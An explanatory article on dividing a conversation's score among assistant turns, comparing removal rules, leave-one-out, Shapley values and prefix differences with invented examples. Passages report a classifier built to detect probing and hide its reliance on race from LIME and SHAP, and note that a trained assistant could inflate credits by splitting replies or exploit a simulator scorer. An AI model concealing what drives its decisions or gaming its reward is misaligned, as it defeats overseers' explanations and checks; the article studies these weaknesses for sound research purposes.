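# Crediting individual dialogue turns by counterfactual ablation and Shapley values

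## Dividing one conversation score among several assistant turns

Turn-level credit assignment means estimating how much each message from an AI assistant contributed to the outcome of a whole conversation. It is needed mainly in training. Chat assistants run on large language models (LLMs), which write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers improve these models by reinforcement learning, which scores the text a model writes, then makes the tokens in high-scoring text more probable and those in low-scoring text less probable.

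In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge individual replies, and developers fit a reward model to those judgements. The reward model takes the conversation so far and one new reply as input and outputs a score for that reply. Developers then train the assistant to write replies that score highly. RLHF therefore needs a judgement on every reply, which few people will supply for long conversations. *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,656 recorded video conversations that averaged 31 minutes, with one overall rating from a survey question about how positive or negative a participant felt during the conversation. Such ratings are easy to collect, but standard RLHF can't use them directly because they don't score individual replies.

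An assistant turn is one message by the assistant. The conversation score is a single number for the whole dialogue. The scorer that produces it may be a human rater, a reward model that reads the full transcript, an LLM prompted to act as judge, or a check on whether the task succeeded. *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a different scorer for each of its tasks. It scored maths tutoring by the correctness of the answer, document writing by overlap with a target text, and medical consultations by an LLM judge's grade of the diagnosis and advice. In each task, the score comes only once, after the last turn. A turn's credit is the share of that score, positive or negative, that some rule assigns to it.

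Suppose a user writes that they want to cancel a subscription. In turn 1 the assistant asks which plan they have, and the user says it is the annual one. In turn 2 the assistant gives the right steps for cancelling an annual plan. The user writes "ok", and in turn 3 the assistant repeats the steps. An LLM judge scores the transcript 8 out of 10.

### When every turn receives the whole score

The simplest rule leaves the 8 undivided and gives every assistant turn the same credit. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used training algorithm, has the model produce several conversations from the same starting point, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the model handles the cancellation request four times and the conversations score 8, 6, 2 and 8. The average is 6 and the standard deviation about 2.4, so the four results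 become +0.8, 0, −1.6 and +0.8. The update then weights every token the assistant wrote by the result for its conversation. If the dialogue above is one of the 8s, training reinforces the sensible question, the correct steps and the pointless repetition equally. If the conversation that scored 2 also opened with a sensible question, training discourages the question there.

Giving every turn the same credit can work, because a helpful reply will appear more often in above-average conversations than in below-average ones. The errors therefore tend to cancel, but only over many samples. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of agents that search and write reports, describes the shared weight as simple and robust but slow to pass credit back to early steps that mattered. Longer conversations make this worse. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*,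 a survey of credit assignment for LLMs, reports that tool-using agents take 10 to more than 100 turns per task, and notes that one wrong tool call at turn 3 then gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

The largest measured gap between training with and without per-turn credit comes from emotional conversations. In *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2026), an LLM played the user in 2,222 scenarios, many involving someone angry or in distress. After each assistant reply, the simulator updated its ratings of how upset the user was and how willing they were to engage. The final ratings determined the conversation score, which was positive if the user ended better off than they began and negative if worse off. Before training, an 8-billion-parameter model scored −22.4. Training on the final score alone raised this to −4.9, and progress stopped after about 80 steps. With per-turn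 credit added, the same model reached +22.4.

That credit came from the simulator's updates. Each turn earned the improvement in the user's state that followed it, minus the average improvement per turn in that conversation. The subtraction makes the additions sum to zero, so they shift weight between turns without changing the overall verdict. Without it, the model reached only +10.0. The simulator that supplied the credits also graded the result, so part of the gain may be skill at scoring well with that simulator. But the fully trained model still scored +16.6 with a different LLM playing the user, which suggests that much of the gain is real.

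Other experiments gave similar results with smaller margins. *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on an emotional-support benchmark from 53.5 to 56.8 using GRPO with one score per dialogue, and to 68.4 using per-turn credits from a judge that assessed every reply. These are averages over three training runs. Wang and colleagues' results varied more by task. Their method trains a reward model on final outcomes and uses it to split each conversation's score among the turns. Compared with GRPO on the undivided score, it gained 25.3% in maths tutoring and 11.3% in medical consultation, but only 1.6% in document writing. Under GRPO, splitting the score at random did slightly worse on all three tasks than giving every turn the whole score, so separate scores evidently don't help unless they carry some information about each turn.

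None of these experiments removed a turn and rescored the conversation. They are good evidence that per-turn credit can be useful, but they don't settle how best to compute it.

### Scoring conversations that never took place

Checking which kinds of turn appear in high-scoring conversations cannot always supply the missing information. Zhang constructs a case where it fails, which translates easily into dialogue. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of user, and nothing in the text reveals which kind is writing. For some unrecorded reason, the assistant asks a clarifying question of every user of the first kind and answers every user of the second kind at once. Every conversation succeeds. One possibility is that the first kind needed the question and the second kind would have succeeded with or without it. Asking everyone would then raise the success rate by 50 percentage points compared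 with asking no one. Another possibility is that the first kind would have succeeded without the question and the second kind would have failed if asked. Asking everyone would then lower the rate by 50 points. The logs are identical in both cases, so no calculation on them can recover even the sign of the question's credit.

The alternative is to change the conversation and score it again. A counterfactual dialogue is a version of the conversation with one or more of the original turns removed or replaced. The terms for describing these versions come from cooperative game theory, which studies how partners should split what they earn together. The partners are called "players", and a coalition is any subset S of them. *SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a training method for negotiation and persuasion, treats each utterance by the agent under training as a player. The other speaker's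 messages are context that affects the score but receives no credit, since training changes only the agent.

A coalition S is a set of assistant turns, and the value function v(S) is the score of the dialogue when we keep those turns and remove the other assistant turns. So v(all turns) is the score of the real conversation, and v(no turns) is the score with every assistant turn removed.

There is more than one way to obtain v(S). The plain way hands the shortened transcript to the scorer as it stands. Feng and colleagues instead treat the shortened transcript as the beginning of a new conversation. They let the agent and a simulated partner carry on from it until the dialogue ends, do this J times, and average the scores U of the resulting dialogues τ:

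v(S) = (1/J) · [U(τ₁) + … + U(τ_J)], with J = 2 in their experiments.

Each simulated continuation is called a rollout. Scoring rollouts can credit an utterance that achieves little by itself but makes a later agreement possible, which a score of the observed ending may miss. Scoring rollouts and scoring the transcript as it stands can give very different results. For example, an agent that starts again from an empty history may do quite well, but an empty transcript scored as it stands will do badly.

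Both definitions require scores for conversations that never took place. A user who rated a real conversation cannot say how they would have rated it without the second reply, so in practice a reward model or an LLM judge has to grade these conversations, and its errors affect the credits.

### The eight scores of the cancellation dialogue

A dialogue with n assistant turns has 2ⁿ coalitions, counting the empty one and the full one. Three turns give eight. Suppose that when a turn comes out, the user's reply to it comes out too, which is how Feng and colleagues rebuild a history, and that the judge grades each transcript as it stands. The scores, invented like the dialogue, are these:

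| Assistant turns kept | v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 2 |
| 1 (asks which plan) | 2 |
| 2 (gives the steps) | 6 |
| 3 (repeats the steps) | 6 |
| 1 and 2 | 8 |
| 1 and 3 | 8 |
| 2 and 3 | 6 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 8 |

With no assistant turns, the judge gives the transcript 2 because the request goes unanswered but nothing false or rude is said. With turn 1 alone, the user has named their plan but is no closer to cancelling, so the score stays at 2. Turn 2 alone supplies most of what the user came for, the correct steps for cancelling an annual plan. It scores only 6 because nothing in this version establishes that the user has an annual plan. Turn 3 alone also scores 6, since it contains the same steps and no longer repeats turn 2.

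Turns 1 and 2 together make a competent exchange in which the assistant finds out the plan and then gives the matching steps. The judge gives this pair 8, withholding two points because the user still has to do the cancelling. Turns 1 and 3 together read almost the same as turns 1 and 2, and also score 8. Without the question, turns 2 and 3 give the user the same unconfirmed steps twice, which is no better than giving them once, so they score 6. The full conversation scores 8 because this judge neither penalizes nor rewards the repetition. A stricter judge might have taken a point off, which could change every credit that depends on the affected scores.

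Dividing the score means giving each of the three turns a number for how much it contributed to the result. The number can be negative or zero. This is difficult because the user received the steps twice but needed them only once, and because the question is useless without steps to follow it.

### Three things a credit can mean

Readers who divide the score differently may be answering different questions. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds the same problem in the research literature, where researchers agree on an intuitive notion of credit but measure it in incompatible ways. For dialogue turns, it helps to separate three questions.

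**Did the turn matter to this transcript?** Answering this means comparing the conversation that took place with the same conversation without the turn. A turn in a conversation can be correct and still make no difference. The survey illustrates this with a small game in which the player's first move alone decides whether a reward follows. Once that move is right, every later move is equally good, so none of them matters.

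A turn can be scored by comparing it with what the model would usually have said, rather than with no reply at all. Reinforcement learning calls this quantity the advantage. It is the expected final score after this reply, minus the expected final score from the same point in the conversation, averaged over the replies the model tends to give. A flawless reply scores close to zero if the model nearly always replies that well. This is often appropriate for training, since there is little left to reinforce, but it is less suited to giving credit for a good reply. Estimating the advantage requires simulated continuations of the conversation. *Deal or No Deal?* (2017) describes a negotiating program that drafted several candidate messages, simulated the rest of the negotiation repeatedly after each, and averaged the rewards. The program used these averages to choose its next message, but they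 could also be used to grade a message already sent.

**What is the turn's fair share of the total?** The credits should add up to what the assistant's turns achieved together, v(all turns) minus v(no turns), a property known as efficiency. In the cancellation dialogue, that is 8 − 2 = 6 points. The judge gives an unanswered request 2 points, which are not credited to any turn. Credits that answer the other two questions don't have to meet this constraint and may sum to more or less than 6.

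Much confusion comes from using one word for several different quantities. Zhang shows formally that the quantity is different if the reference reply, the way the conversation continues afterwards, or the scorer changes, so a credit figure means little until its author says what was compared.

The social-dialogue system Sotopia-RL and *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) ask an LLM to assign the credit. Other methods fall into four main families. Leave-one-out scores the conversation with and without a turn and credits the turn with the difference. Resampling has the model write other replies at the same point, continues each version to its end, and compares the scores. The Shapley value is the average change in v(S) when a turn joins the coalition S, over all the orders in which the turns could be added. Attention redistribution splits the score over the text in proportion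 to the reward model's attention weights, which set how strongly the model draws on each token when it computes its output, and needs no counterfactual dialogues.

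## Taking a turn out, and what an incoherent transcript does to the score

When a scorer grades a conversation with a turn removed, a removal rule determines what, if anything, goes in that turn's place. Two developers who use the same judge and the same formula can give the same turn very different credits if their removal rules differ.

### Six ways to remove the clarifying question

Suppose turn 1 of the cancellation dialogue is "Which plan do you have?" and the user replies "The annual one". The table shows the result of applying six removal rules to the question. Everything from the steps onward stays the same. The credit is the real conversation's score, 8, minus the new score. The scores are again invented.

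| Removal rule | What stands between the user's request and the steps | Score | Credit for turn 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the assistant's message | "The annual one" | 7 | 1 |
| Delete the message and the user's reply | nothing | 6 | 2 |
| Fixed placeholder | "(message removed)", then "The annual one" | 5 | 3 |
| Neutral message | "Thanks for your message", then "The annual one" | 7 | 1 |
| Random message | "Your parcel should arrive on Tuesday", then "The annual one" | 4 | 4 |
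| Model rewrites the gap | "Is that a monthly or an annual plan?", then "The annual one" | 8 | 0 |

Deleting only the assistant's message leaves the user answering a question that is no longer in the transcript. The plan is still there and the steps still match it, so this comparison misses the question's main benefit, which was finding out the plan. It measures only the assistant's words and holds fixed everything that followed from them. That works better for turn 2, whose value lies in its own text, than for a question.

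Software can make this rule hard to follow. Some chat models accept only alternating user and assistant messages, so a developer who deletes an assistant message has to merge the user messages on either side of it. Tool-using agents have a similar limit. *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (2026) deletes a model's reasoning from earlier turns to see how its later answers change, but keeps the reasoning for tool calls still in progress because the companies that host the models reject requests without it.

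The earlier table of eight scores used a rule that deletes the question together with the user's reply. The resulting transcript reads naturally and loses points only for the unconfirmed plan. This comparison measures the whole exchange, so the assistant gets credit for the information its question drew out. But a reply can also contain things the assistant did not ask for. If the user had written "The annual one, and you charged me twice", the rule would delete the complaint too. An assistant that ignored the complaint would then score higher without turn 1, and the question would lose credit because of a mistake made in turn 2.

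A fixed placeholder keeps the order of speakers and compares every turn with the same string. In the example, the judge treats "(message removed)" as something the assistant sent to a customer and marks it down. Another judge might recognise it as an editor's note and deduct nothing. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses blank space as the placeholder when dividing a score within a single reply.

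Replacing a turn with a neutral message measures what the turn added beyond a polite acknowledgement, but it is hard to find a message that is neutral everywhere. "Thanks for your message" does little harm after a request to cancel, but it is a bad reply to someone who has just reported a death in the family. Any turn at that point would get extra credit just because its replacement was so bad.

To replace a turn with a random message, the developer draws assistant turns from other conversations and averages the scores over many draws. This compares the original turn with the reply of an assistant that hasn't read the conversation. Most draws will make no sense in context, so almost any relevant reply gets a large credit, and the rule distinguishes poorly between good and mediocre replies.

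The last rule asks a model to write something that fits the text on both sides of the gap. Here the user's reply, "The annual one", reveals the missing question, so the model writes nearly the same question, the score stays at 8, and turn 1 gets no credit. The rule measures how far the turn differs from what a reader would expect from the surrounding text. Models are moderately good at this kind of reconstruction. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) tested them on reconstructing one speaker's side of a conversation. In one configuration, an LLM grader scored the results 3.81 out of 5 for fitting the context and 2.84 for matching the meaning of the real turn. A developer can hide the later text from the model, but then the user's original reply may no longer fit, and the developer has to simulate the rest of the conversation again.

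One question can earn anything from 0 to 4 points, depending on the rule. Part of that range is legitimate, because the rules compare the question with different alternatives. The rest comes from how the judge scores an incoherent transcript.

### Lost content and the cost of the gap

A fall in the score after a removal can have two causes:

v(all turns) − v(all turns except one) = value of the lost content + cost of the gap

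When only the assistant's message is deleted, the transcript still contains everything the user needed, but the judge takes off a point because the conversation no longer makes sense. The lost point is almost entirely a penalty for the gap. Credit calculated this way rewards the message for being part of a coherent conversation, which is true of nearly every turn. The Shapley value averages over many transcripts with gaps, so this penalty can enter its credits repeatedly.

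Developers sometimes build in the penalty for incoherence deliberately. *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025) describes a reward model trained on examples of good and bad replies. The bad replies fell into five categories of inappropriate or incoherent reply, including repetition of the previous turn. This is sensible in ordinary use, since assistants do produce incoherent replies and users dislike them. In a counterfactual dialogue, however, the experimenter caused the incoherence, and the scorer cannot account for that.

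The gap left by a removed turn may not lower the score by a fixed amount that a developer could measure once and subtract. Transcripts with missing turns are out of distribution for a reward model trained only on real conversations, meaning they are unlike the data it learned from. The model still outputs a score for each, though it wasn't trained to score them.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) explains what is wrong with such numbers. The paper is about feature attribution, which credits the parts of an input, such as the words of a text, for a model's output. In its example, a model learns to label single words as positive or negative. To measure how much the word "awful" matters, an experimenter replaces it with a special mask symbol and looks at the change in output. The model never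 saw that symbol while learning to label words, so its output for the symbol depends largely on its random starting values and other accidents of training. The measured importance of "awful" therefore depends on those accidents too.

Hase and colleagues argue that if replacing a word changes a particular trained model's output, the replacement clearly caused the change. They therefore reject the simpler complaint that nobody can tell whether the change comes from lost information or from an unfamiliar input. The problem is that people take the result to describe what the model learned from its data, when only part of it does. The same argument applies to reward models. Two reward models could be trained on the same ratings and give the same score to every real conversation, but still score the cancellation dialogue differently once its question is removed, because the ratings didn't determine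 the score for that case.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how much a model's behaviour on altered inputs can differ from its behaviour on real ones. LIME and SHAP explain a model's output by changing parts of the input and observing the result; SHAP estimates Shapley values. One of their datasets held records of 6,172 criminal defendants in a Florida county, labelled by risk of reoffending, and for it they built a classifier that decided by race alone. They then trained a second model to recognise records that LIME or SHAP had altered, which was easy because altered records look quite unlike real ones. The combined system used race on real records and a harmless invented feature on altered ones. Slack and colleagues report that neither tool flagged race as important for any test record.

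That result needed an adversary, but the weakness the adversary exploited is also present in an ordinary reward model. Credits calculated from altered transcripts describe how the scorer behaves on those transcripts, and it may behave differently on real ones. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives an example with no adversary, an image classifier that happens to output "dog" whenever many random pixels are black. If the experimenter removes pixels by blackening them, that quirk can strongly affect the explanation of any picture of a dog.

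### How scorers treat damaged text

An LLM judge may cope better with an incoherent transcript than a reward model, since the text it learned from probably included garbled and incomplete conversations. There appears to be no published test of how much a judge's or a reward model's score changes when a turn is deleted to credit it. The nearest measurement is in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues, 2023), which tested 30 models as dialogue judges on deliberately damaged dialogues. A March 2023 version of ChatGPT detected 53.5% of the dialogues with shuffled utterances and 73% of those with replaced utterances. Some of the open models detected none.

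These models are old, and current judges may do much better. If they behave similarly, though, the effect of a gap is worse than a fixed penalty. A judge that reacts to about half of all disordered dialogues adds a penalty to some credits but not others, so no single correction removes it. A judge that never reacts to disorder would add no penalty for the gap, but it may also fail to register that an important turn is missing.

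Other experiments have altered or shortened dialogues to test something else. *MORTAR* (2024) changes the sequence of questions in a dialogue to find faults in the system that answers them. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) gives models either the full conversation or a reduced version, and an LLM judge compares the resulting answers. The judge agreed with one of the researchers about quality in 74 of 80 cases. That is encouraging for using LLM judges to compare finished replies, but it doesn't show how they would grade a transcript with a turn missing.

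The best recent evidence directly comparing removal rules concerns single words. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) audited small decision models, which output a probability for each of a few fixed answers rather than text. Delaunay compared the removal rules on the smallest model, which has 0.8 billion parameters, using 100 inputs. In one task, the model decided whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the other, it judged how urgently a hospital patient needs care.

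Delaunay ranked the words of each input by importance with several methods, including KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from up to 512 versions of the text with different words missing. The audit then removed the top-ranked words, from 1% of the text up to 50%, either by deleting them and closing up the text or by replacing each with a mask placeholder. The average fall in the probability of the model's original answer is the ranking's comprehensiveness, and a larger fall suggests that the ranking found the words that mattered. On the sentence task with three possible answers, KernelSHAP's comprehensiveness was 0.658 with deletion and 0.584 with the placeholder.

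Delaunay takes this as confirmation that the placeholder is foreign to these models, which never saw it in pretraining. The results for a random ranking of the words support this more strongly than KernelSHAP's do. On the same task, removing randomly chosen words lowered the probability by 0.195 with deletion and by 0.297 with the placeholder. Both rules removed the same content on average, so the placeholder most likely caused the extra drop of about 0.1. In all four combinations of task and question tested, KernelSHAP's comprehensiveness was lower with the placeholder than with deletion, and the random ranking's was higher. On the sentence task, KernelSHAP's lead over the random ranking shrank from 0.46 to 0.29, so the placeholder makes it harder to tell important words from unimportant ones.

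This doesn't prove that deletion is accurate. Removing a word often breaks the sentence's grammar, and part of the 0.195 may be a penalty for that. The result also doesn't hold for every model. For models that haven't been trained on altered inputs, Hase and colleagues recommend using a mask symbol, or hiding the word from the model's attention, over deletion. The difference is probably because much of the earlier work used models like BERT, which are trained to fill in masked words and so have often seen the symbol. The safest method seems to be whichever one produces text most like what the scorer has already seen. For dialogue turns, that would favour deleting the message together with the user's reply, since the result is still a normal conversation. But this extrapolates from words to turns, and a single placeholder in a long transcript may affect the score less than dozens of them in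 one sentence.

### Should the replacement depend on the rest of the conversation?

Researchers who apply Shapley values to features have argued for years about what should stand in for a feature that has been left out. The dispute bears directly on the choice between a random message and a rewritten one. Let f be the model, S the features to keep and R the features to leave out. One side draws replacements for R from the whole dataset, ignoring the features in S:

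v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

The other side draws them only from cases that match the kept features:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

E means the average over the draws. The first formula corresponds to replacing the turn with a random message from another conversation, and the second to having a model write a replacement that fits the rest of the conversation.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue for matching. Unmatched draws splice unrelated cases together and produce inputs that could never occur, a problem they call "garbage-in-garbage-out". They generated 10,000 artificial records of 20 numbers each. In 99% of the records, all 20 numbers were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. The other 1% were outliers, in which the first five numbers were readings of the opposite value. A program learned to pick out the outliers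 without error. A correct explanation must give the five largest credits to the first five numbers, because they make the record an outlier. Unmatched draws failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two-thirds when there was most. Matched draws failed far less often. Unmatched draws failed because mixing numbers from different records breaks the pattern that normal records follow, so the calculation itself creates outliers.

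Frye and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then retrained it to hide its use of the person's sex. The two versions made identical predictions for 98.5% of people. Unmatched draws gave sex a credit of zero in the retrained version, while matched draws produced similar explanations of both versions.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) take the opposite side in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, using a simple example. A function has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs the first: f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data the two inputs are always equal, and each value occurs half the time. Suppose both are 1. The output is 1 and the average output is ½, so there is ½ to divide between the inputs. With matched draws, knowing either input reveals the other, so v({1}) = v({2}) = 1. Each input raises the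 value from ½ to 1 if it comes first and adds nothing if it comes second, so each receives ¼ on average over the two orders. The second input gets half the credit although the function ignores it. With unmatched draws, v({2}) stays at ½, so the first input receives the whole ½ and the second receives nothing.

The same thing can happen in dialogue. Suppose an assistant opens with a friendly greeting only when it goes on to give the right steps, and the judge cares only about the steps. Matched replacement gives the greeting half the credit, because the steps are right whenever there is a greeting. Training on these credits would reinforce greetings, which wouldn't help users.

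Janzing and colleagues want to know how the output responds when somebody changes an input. Frye and colleagues use matched draws to find which features carry information about the output, whichever inputs the model uses. Training requires the first kind of answer, since the developer is about to change how the assistant behaves and cares what will happen as a result. That favours choosing the replacement without regard to the rest of the conversation. But the objection from Frye and colleagues still applies to the scoring. If the replacement is a message about a parcel in the middle of a cancellation, the credit may depend mostly on how the scorer handles an incoherent transcript.

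As a compromise, *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes keeping the intervention but restricting it to realistic inputs. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) offers another, splitting the value to show what the model contributes and what the dependencies between features contribute. Neither fits conversation exactly. Janzing and colleagues assume that an experimenter can change some inputs without affecting the others, which is true of numbers fed to a program. In a conversation, later messages partly result from earlier ones. The user wrote "The annual one" because the assistant asked, so a transcript with a different question and the same answer describes an exchange that could hardly have happened.

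Training the scorer on broken transcripts is a possible remedy, though perhaps not a complete one. Hase and colleagues did this for text classifiers by adding to each training batch a copy of every text with most of its words removed and the correct label unchanged. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of only 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, and the models became much more robust to missing words. A developer could train a reward model the same way on conversations with turns missing, giving each the score of the complete conversation.

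A model trained this way learns to predict the complete conversation's score from whatever part of it remains, which is a problem for credit assignment. Given the cancellation dialogue without its question, it would estimate how conversations containing the remaining steps usually turn out, and that estimate could be close to 8. The training therefore has the same flaw as matched replacement, which credits turns for the other turns they tend to appear with. Ratings of conversations in which the assistant actually skipped the question would avoid this flaw, but they cost much more to collect.

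### Removing a turn that carries no content

After choosing a removal rule, a developer can estimate how much of a turn's credit comes from the gap left by removing it. Suppose that in some conversations the assistant writes "Are you still there?" and the user replies "Yes". Deleting only the assistant's message removes nothing useful, but it leaves a "Yes" that answers no question. If the judge's score falls from 8 to 7.2 on average over many such conversations, the gap lowers the score by about 0.8 points under this rule. Turn 1 of the cancellation dialogue earned 1 point under the same rule, and most of that now seems to come from the gap.

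*Null importance* (2026) formalizes "carries no content" by calling a feature causally null if setting it to any of its possible values leaves the distribution of outcomes unchanged. No turn in a conversation would strictly meet this definition, because any harmless message could be replaced with an insult. For the control, the conversation only needs to be equally good with and without the filler. Human raters can check this by comparing the intact conversations with versions that omit both the filler and its reply.

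The control has to follow the same procedure as the real calculation. Deleting a filler turn that the user never answered would leave a more coherent transcript than most deletions do, so the test would understate the effect of incoherence on the score. Scoring each intact transcript several times also helps, because the variation between runs shows how much the judge's score moves when the transcript hasn't changed. Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues averaged five runs of each commercial model. The spread of the control's results matters as well as their average. If removing filler moves the score by anything from −2 to +1, a credit of 1 for a single turn means very little, even if the average shift is zero.

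Subtracting the control's average score drop from every credit is only a rough correction. A missing question may leave a gap that disturbs the judge more than a missing "Are you still there?" does, and a conversation that already scores badly has fewer points left to lose. The control is more useful for showing which removal rule disturbs the judge least and which credits are too small to trust.

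Tests that add irrelevant text take less work than tests that remove it, and a few exist. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) gave completely irrelevant information to LLM judges that rate the safety of requests and replies, and most judges' accuracy scores hardly changed. Delaunay's audit found that asking a decision model two questions at once could change its answers, and it used a similar check. On the smallest model, adding a second question about the same text flipped 22.4% of the yes-or-no answers, while adding a pointless one ("Is the text written in English?") flipped only 0.9%, so the content of the second question was clearly responsible. For questions with several options, the rates were 5.1% and 4.0%, so most of that smaller effect seems to come from having any second question at all.

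A scorer that is unaffected by added text may still be disrupted by deleted text. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, inserted an emotional clause into neutral sentences or deleted the one emotional word from others, then checked whether attribution methods could identify which internal features of a small language model had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the methods scored 0.792 for insertions and 0.520 for deletions. Attribution methods that agreed closely with one another agreed poorly with the effects of changing the features directly. So if two removal rules rank the turns of a conversation in the same order, that is weak evidence that either ranking is right.

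A removal rule can also be tested on turns known to be bad. *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark for LLM judges, could supply them. It contains pairs of conversations, the worse of which has exactly one flawed assistant reply, and the judge has to pick the better conversation and name the round with the flaw. Removing the flawed reply should raise the score, or at least lower it less than removing a sound one. If it lowers the score just as much, the judge is probably reacting to the gap in the transcript, and credits computed with that rule would reward the assistant for its mistakes.

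## Scoring the conversation with and without one turn

The leave-one-turn-out credit is the simplest of the counterfactual credits and needs only one altered transcript per turn:

credit of turn t = v(all turns) − v(all turns except t)

The full cancellation dialogue scores 8. Without turn 1, the question, it scores 6, so turn 1 earns a credit of 2. Turns 2 and 3 contain the same steps, so removing either one leaves the score at 8, and each earns 0.

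Each credit correctly measures the effect of deleting one turn and keeping the rest. Deleting turn 2 or turn 3 alone leaves the score unchanged, but deleting both lowers it to 2. The credits therefore sum to 2, although the assistant's turns raised the score by 6. Training on them would reinforce the question and give the model no extra reason to supply the steps the user wanted.

Scaling the credits up until they sum to 6 would make this worse, since the question would then get all 6 points. If the assistant had skipped the question and given the steps twice, removing either copy would leave the score at 6, so both turns would earn 0 and there would be no credit to scale.

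### Turns that need each other

Leave-one-turn-out credits are too small when turns are redundant and too large when turns depend on each other. Suppose another company takes cancellations through a web form that asks for a code. The assistant gives the form's address in one turn and the code in the next, and neither is useful alone. The judge scores the conversation 2 with neither turn, 2 with either one, and 8 with both. Removing either turn lowers the score by 6, so each turn gets a credit of 6, and the credits sum to 12 even though the two turns together raise the score by only 6. If ten turns were all necessary, the credits would sum to ten times the gain. An assistant trained on such credits could earn more by splitting one good reply into several necessary turns, unless the developer rescaled the credits.

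The cancellation dialogue shows a mild form of this if it stops after turn 2. Removing the question then lowers the score by 2 points, and removing the steps lowers it by 6. The two turns therefore get 8 points of credit for a gain of 6, because the rule double-counts the 2 points that depend on both turns. If the assistant goes on to repeat itself in turn 3, the credit for the useful reply in turn 2 falls from 6 to 0, even though that reply has not changed.

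### Prefix differences

A prefix is the conversation from its start up to some point. The prefix difference compares the score just after a turn with the score just before it and ignores everything later:

credit of turn t = v(turns 1 to t) − v(turns 1 to t−1)

The cancellation dialogue scores 2, 2, 8 and 8 as its turns are added, so the credits are 0, 6 and 0. Credits always sum to the full gain because every intermediate score is added once and subtracted once. Every prefix is the real beginning of a conversation, so the scorer is never given a conversation with a gap in the middle. A pointless repetition also can't take credit away from an earlier turn.

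The prefix difference undervalues the question by scoring it 0. The user was no closer to cancelling when the assistant asked it, but one turn later, knowing the plan raised the value of the steps by 2 points. The prefix difference credits those points to the steps.

The table applies both rules to the conversations above.

| Conversation | Gain | Leave-one-turn-out credits | Prefix differences |
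|---|---|---|---|
| Question, steps, steps repeated | 6 | 2, 0, 0 | 0, 6, 0 |
| Question, steps | 6 | 2, 6 | 0, 6 |
| Steps given twice, no question | 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |
| Form address, then code | 6 | 6, 6 | 0, 6 |

The two rules disagree because leave-one-turn-out credit measures what a turn adds when all the others are present, while a prefix difference measures what it adds to the turns before it. They would agree if every turn added a fixed number of points regardless of the other turns.

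### Prefix differences in search agents

Researchers have tested prefix differences mainly on search agents, which answer factual questions by querying a search engine over several turns. Each assistant turn contains some reasoning and a query, and the search results take the place of the user's reply. Every training question has a known answer, so developers can score an unfinished conversation without a judge.

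Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) introduced a method of this kind, IGPO, in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*. After each turn, IGPO attaches the right answer to the transcript and computes the average log-probability the model assigns to the answer's tokens. This score is 0 if the model is certain of the tokens and more negative the less likely it finds them. A turn's credit is the increase in this score. If the search results name the person the question asks about, the answer becomes more probable and the query that fetched them gets positive credit. Part of the motive was that GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, since every attempt's score then equals the group's average, even though the turns within those attempts usually differ in how much closer they brought the model to the answer.

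To compensate for delayed effects, IGPO adds to each turn's credit the credits of all later turns, discounted by a constant factor for each turn of distance. With a factor of 0.9, and leaving out IGPO's normalization, the cancellation dialogue's credits of 0, 6 and 0 would become 5.4, 6 and 0. The question now gets credit, but only because it came before something useful, and a remark about the weather in the same place would also have received nine-tenths of whatever credit the steps received.

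Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use the same idea for agents that search, open and scan documents over as many as 60 tool calls. They made two changes to the score. A frozen copy of the model from before training computes the probabilities, so the measure stays the same as the agent learns. And a turn earns credit for the fraction of the remaining distance it covers. Let d be the distance of the answer's average log-probability from 0, plus a small constant. Then

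credit = log(d before the turn / d after the turn)

Halving the log-probability's distance from zero always earns a credit of log 2, about 0.69. In one of the paper's examples, one turn raised the log-probability from −5.12 to −1.57 and another raised it from −10.66 to −7.11. Both gained about 3.55, but the first earned 1.18 and the second only 0.41, because the agent was still far from the answer after the second. On a web-research benchmark, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 30.0 with GRPO alone, 32.4 with plain log-probability differences added as credit, and 35.5 with this formula instead.

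One of their worked examples closely resembles the cancellation dialogue. The question was where a Nepali boxer lost to a Filipino Olympian. The agent searched, opened a match report from the results, and then looked for confirmation. The search received a credit of 0.88, opening the report 5.86, and the confirmation 0.00. The rule correctly gave the confirmation no credit. But the search received less than a sixth of the report's credit, even though the agent could not have opened the report without searching first.

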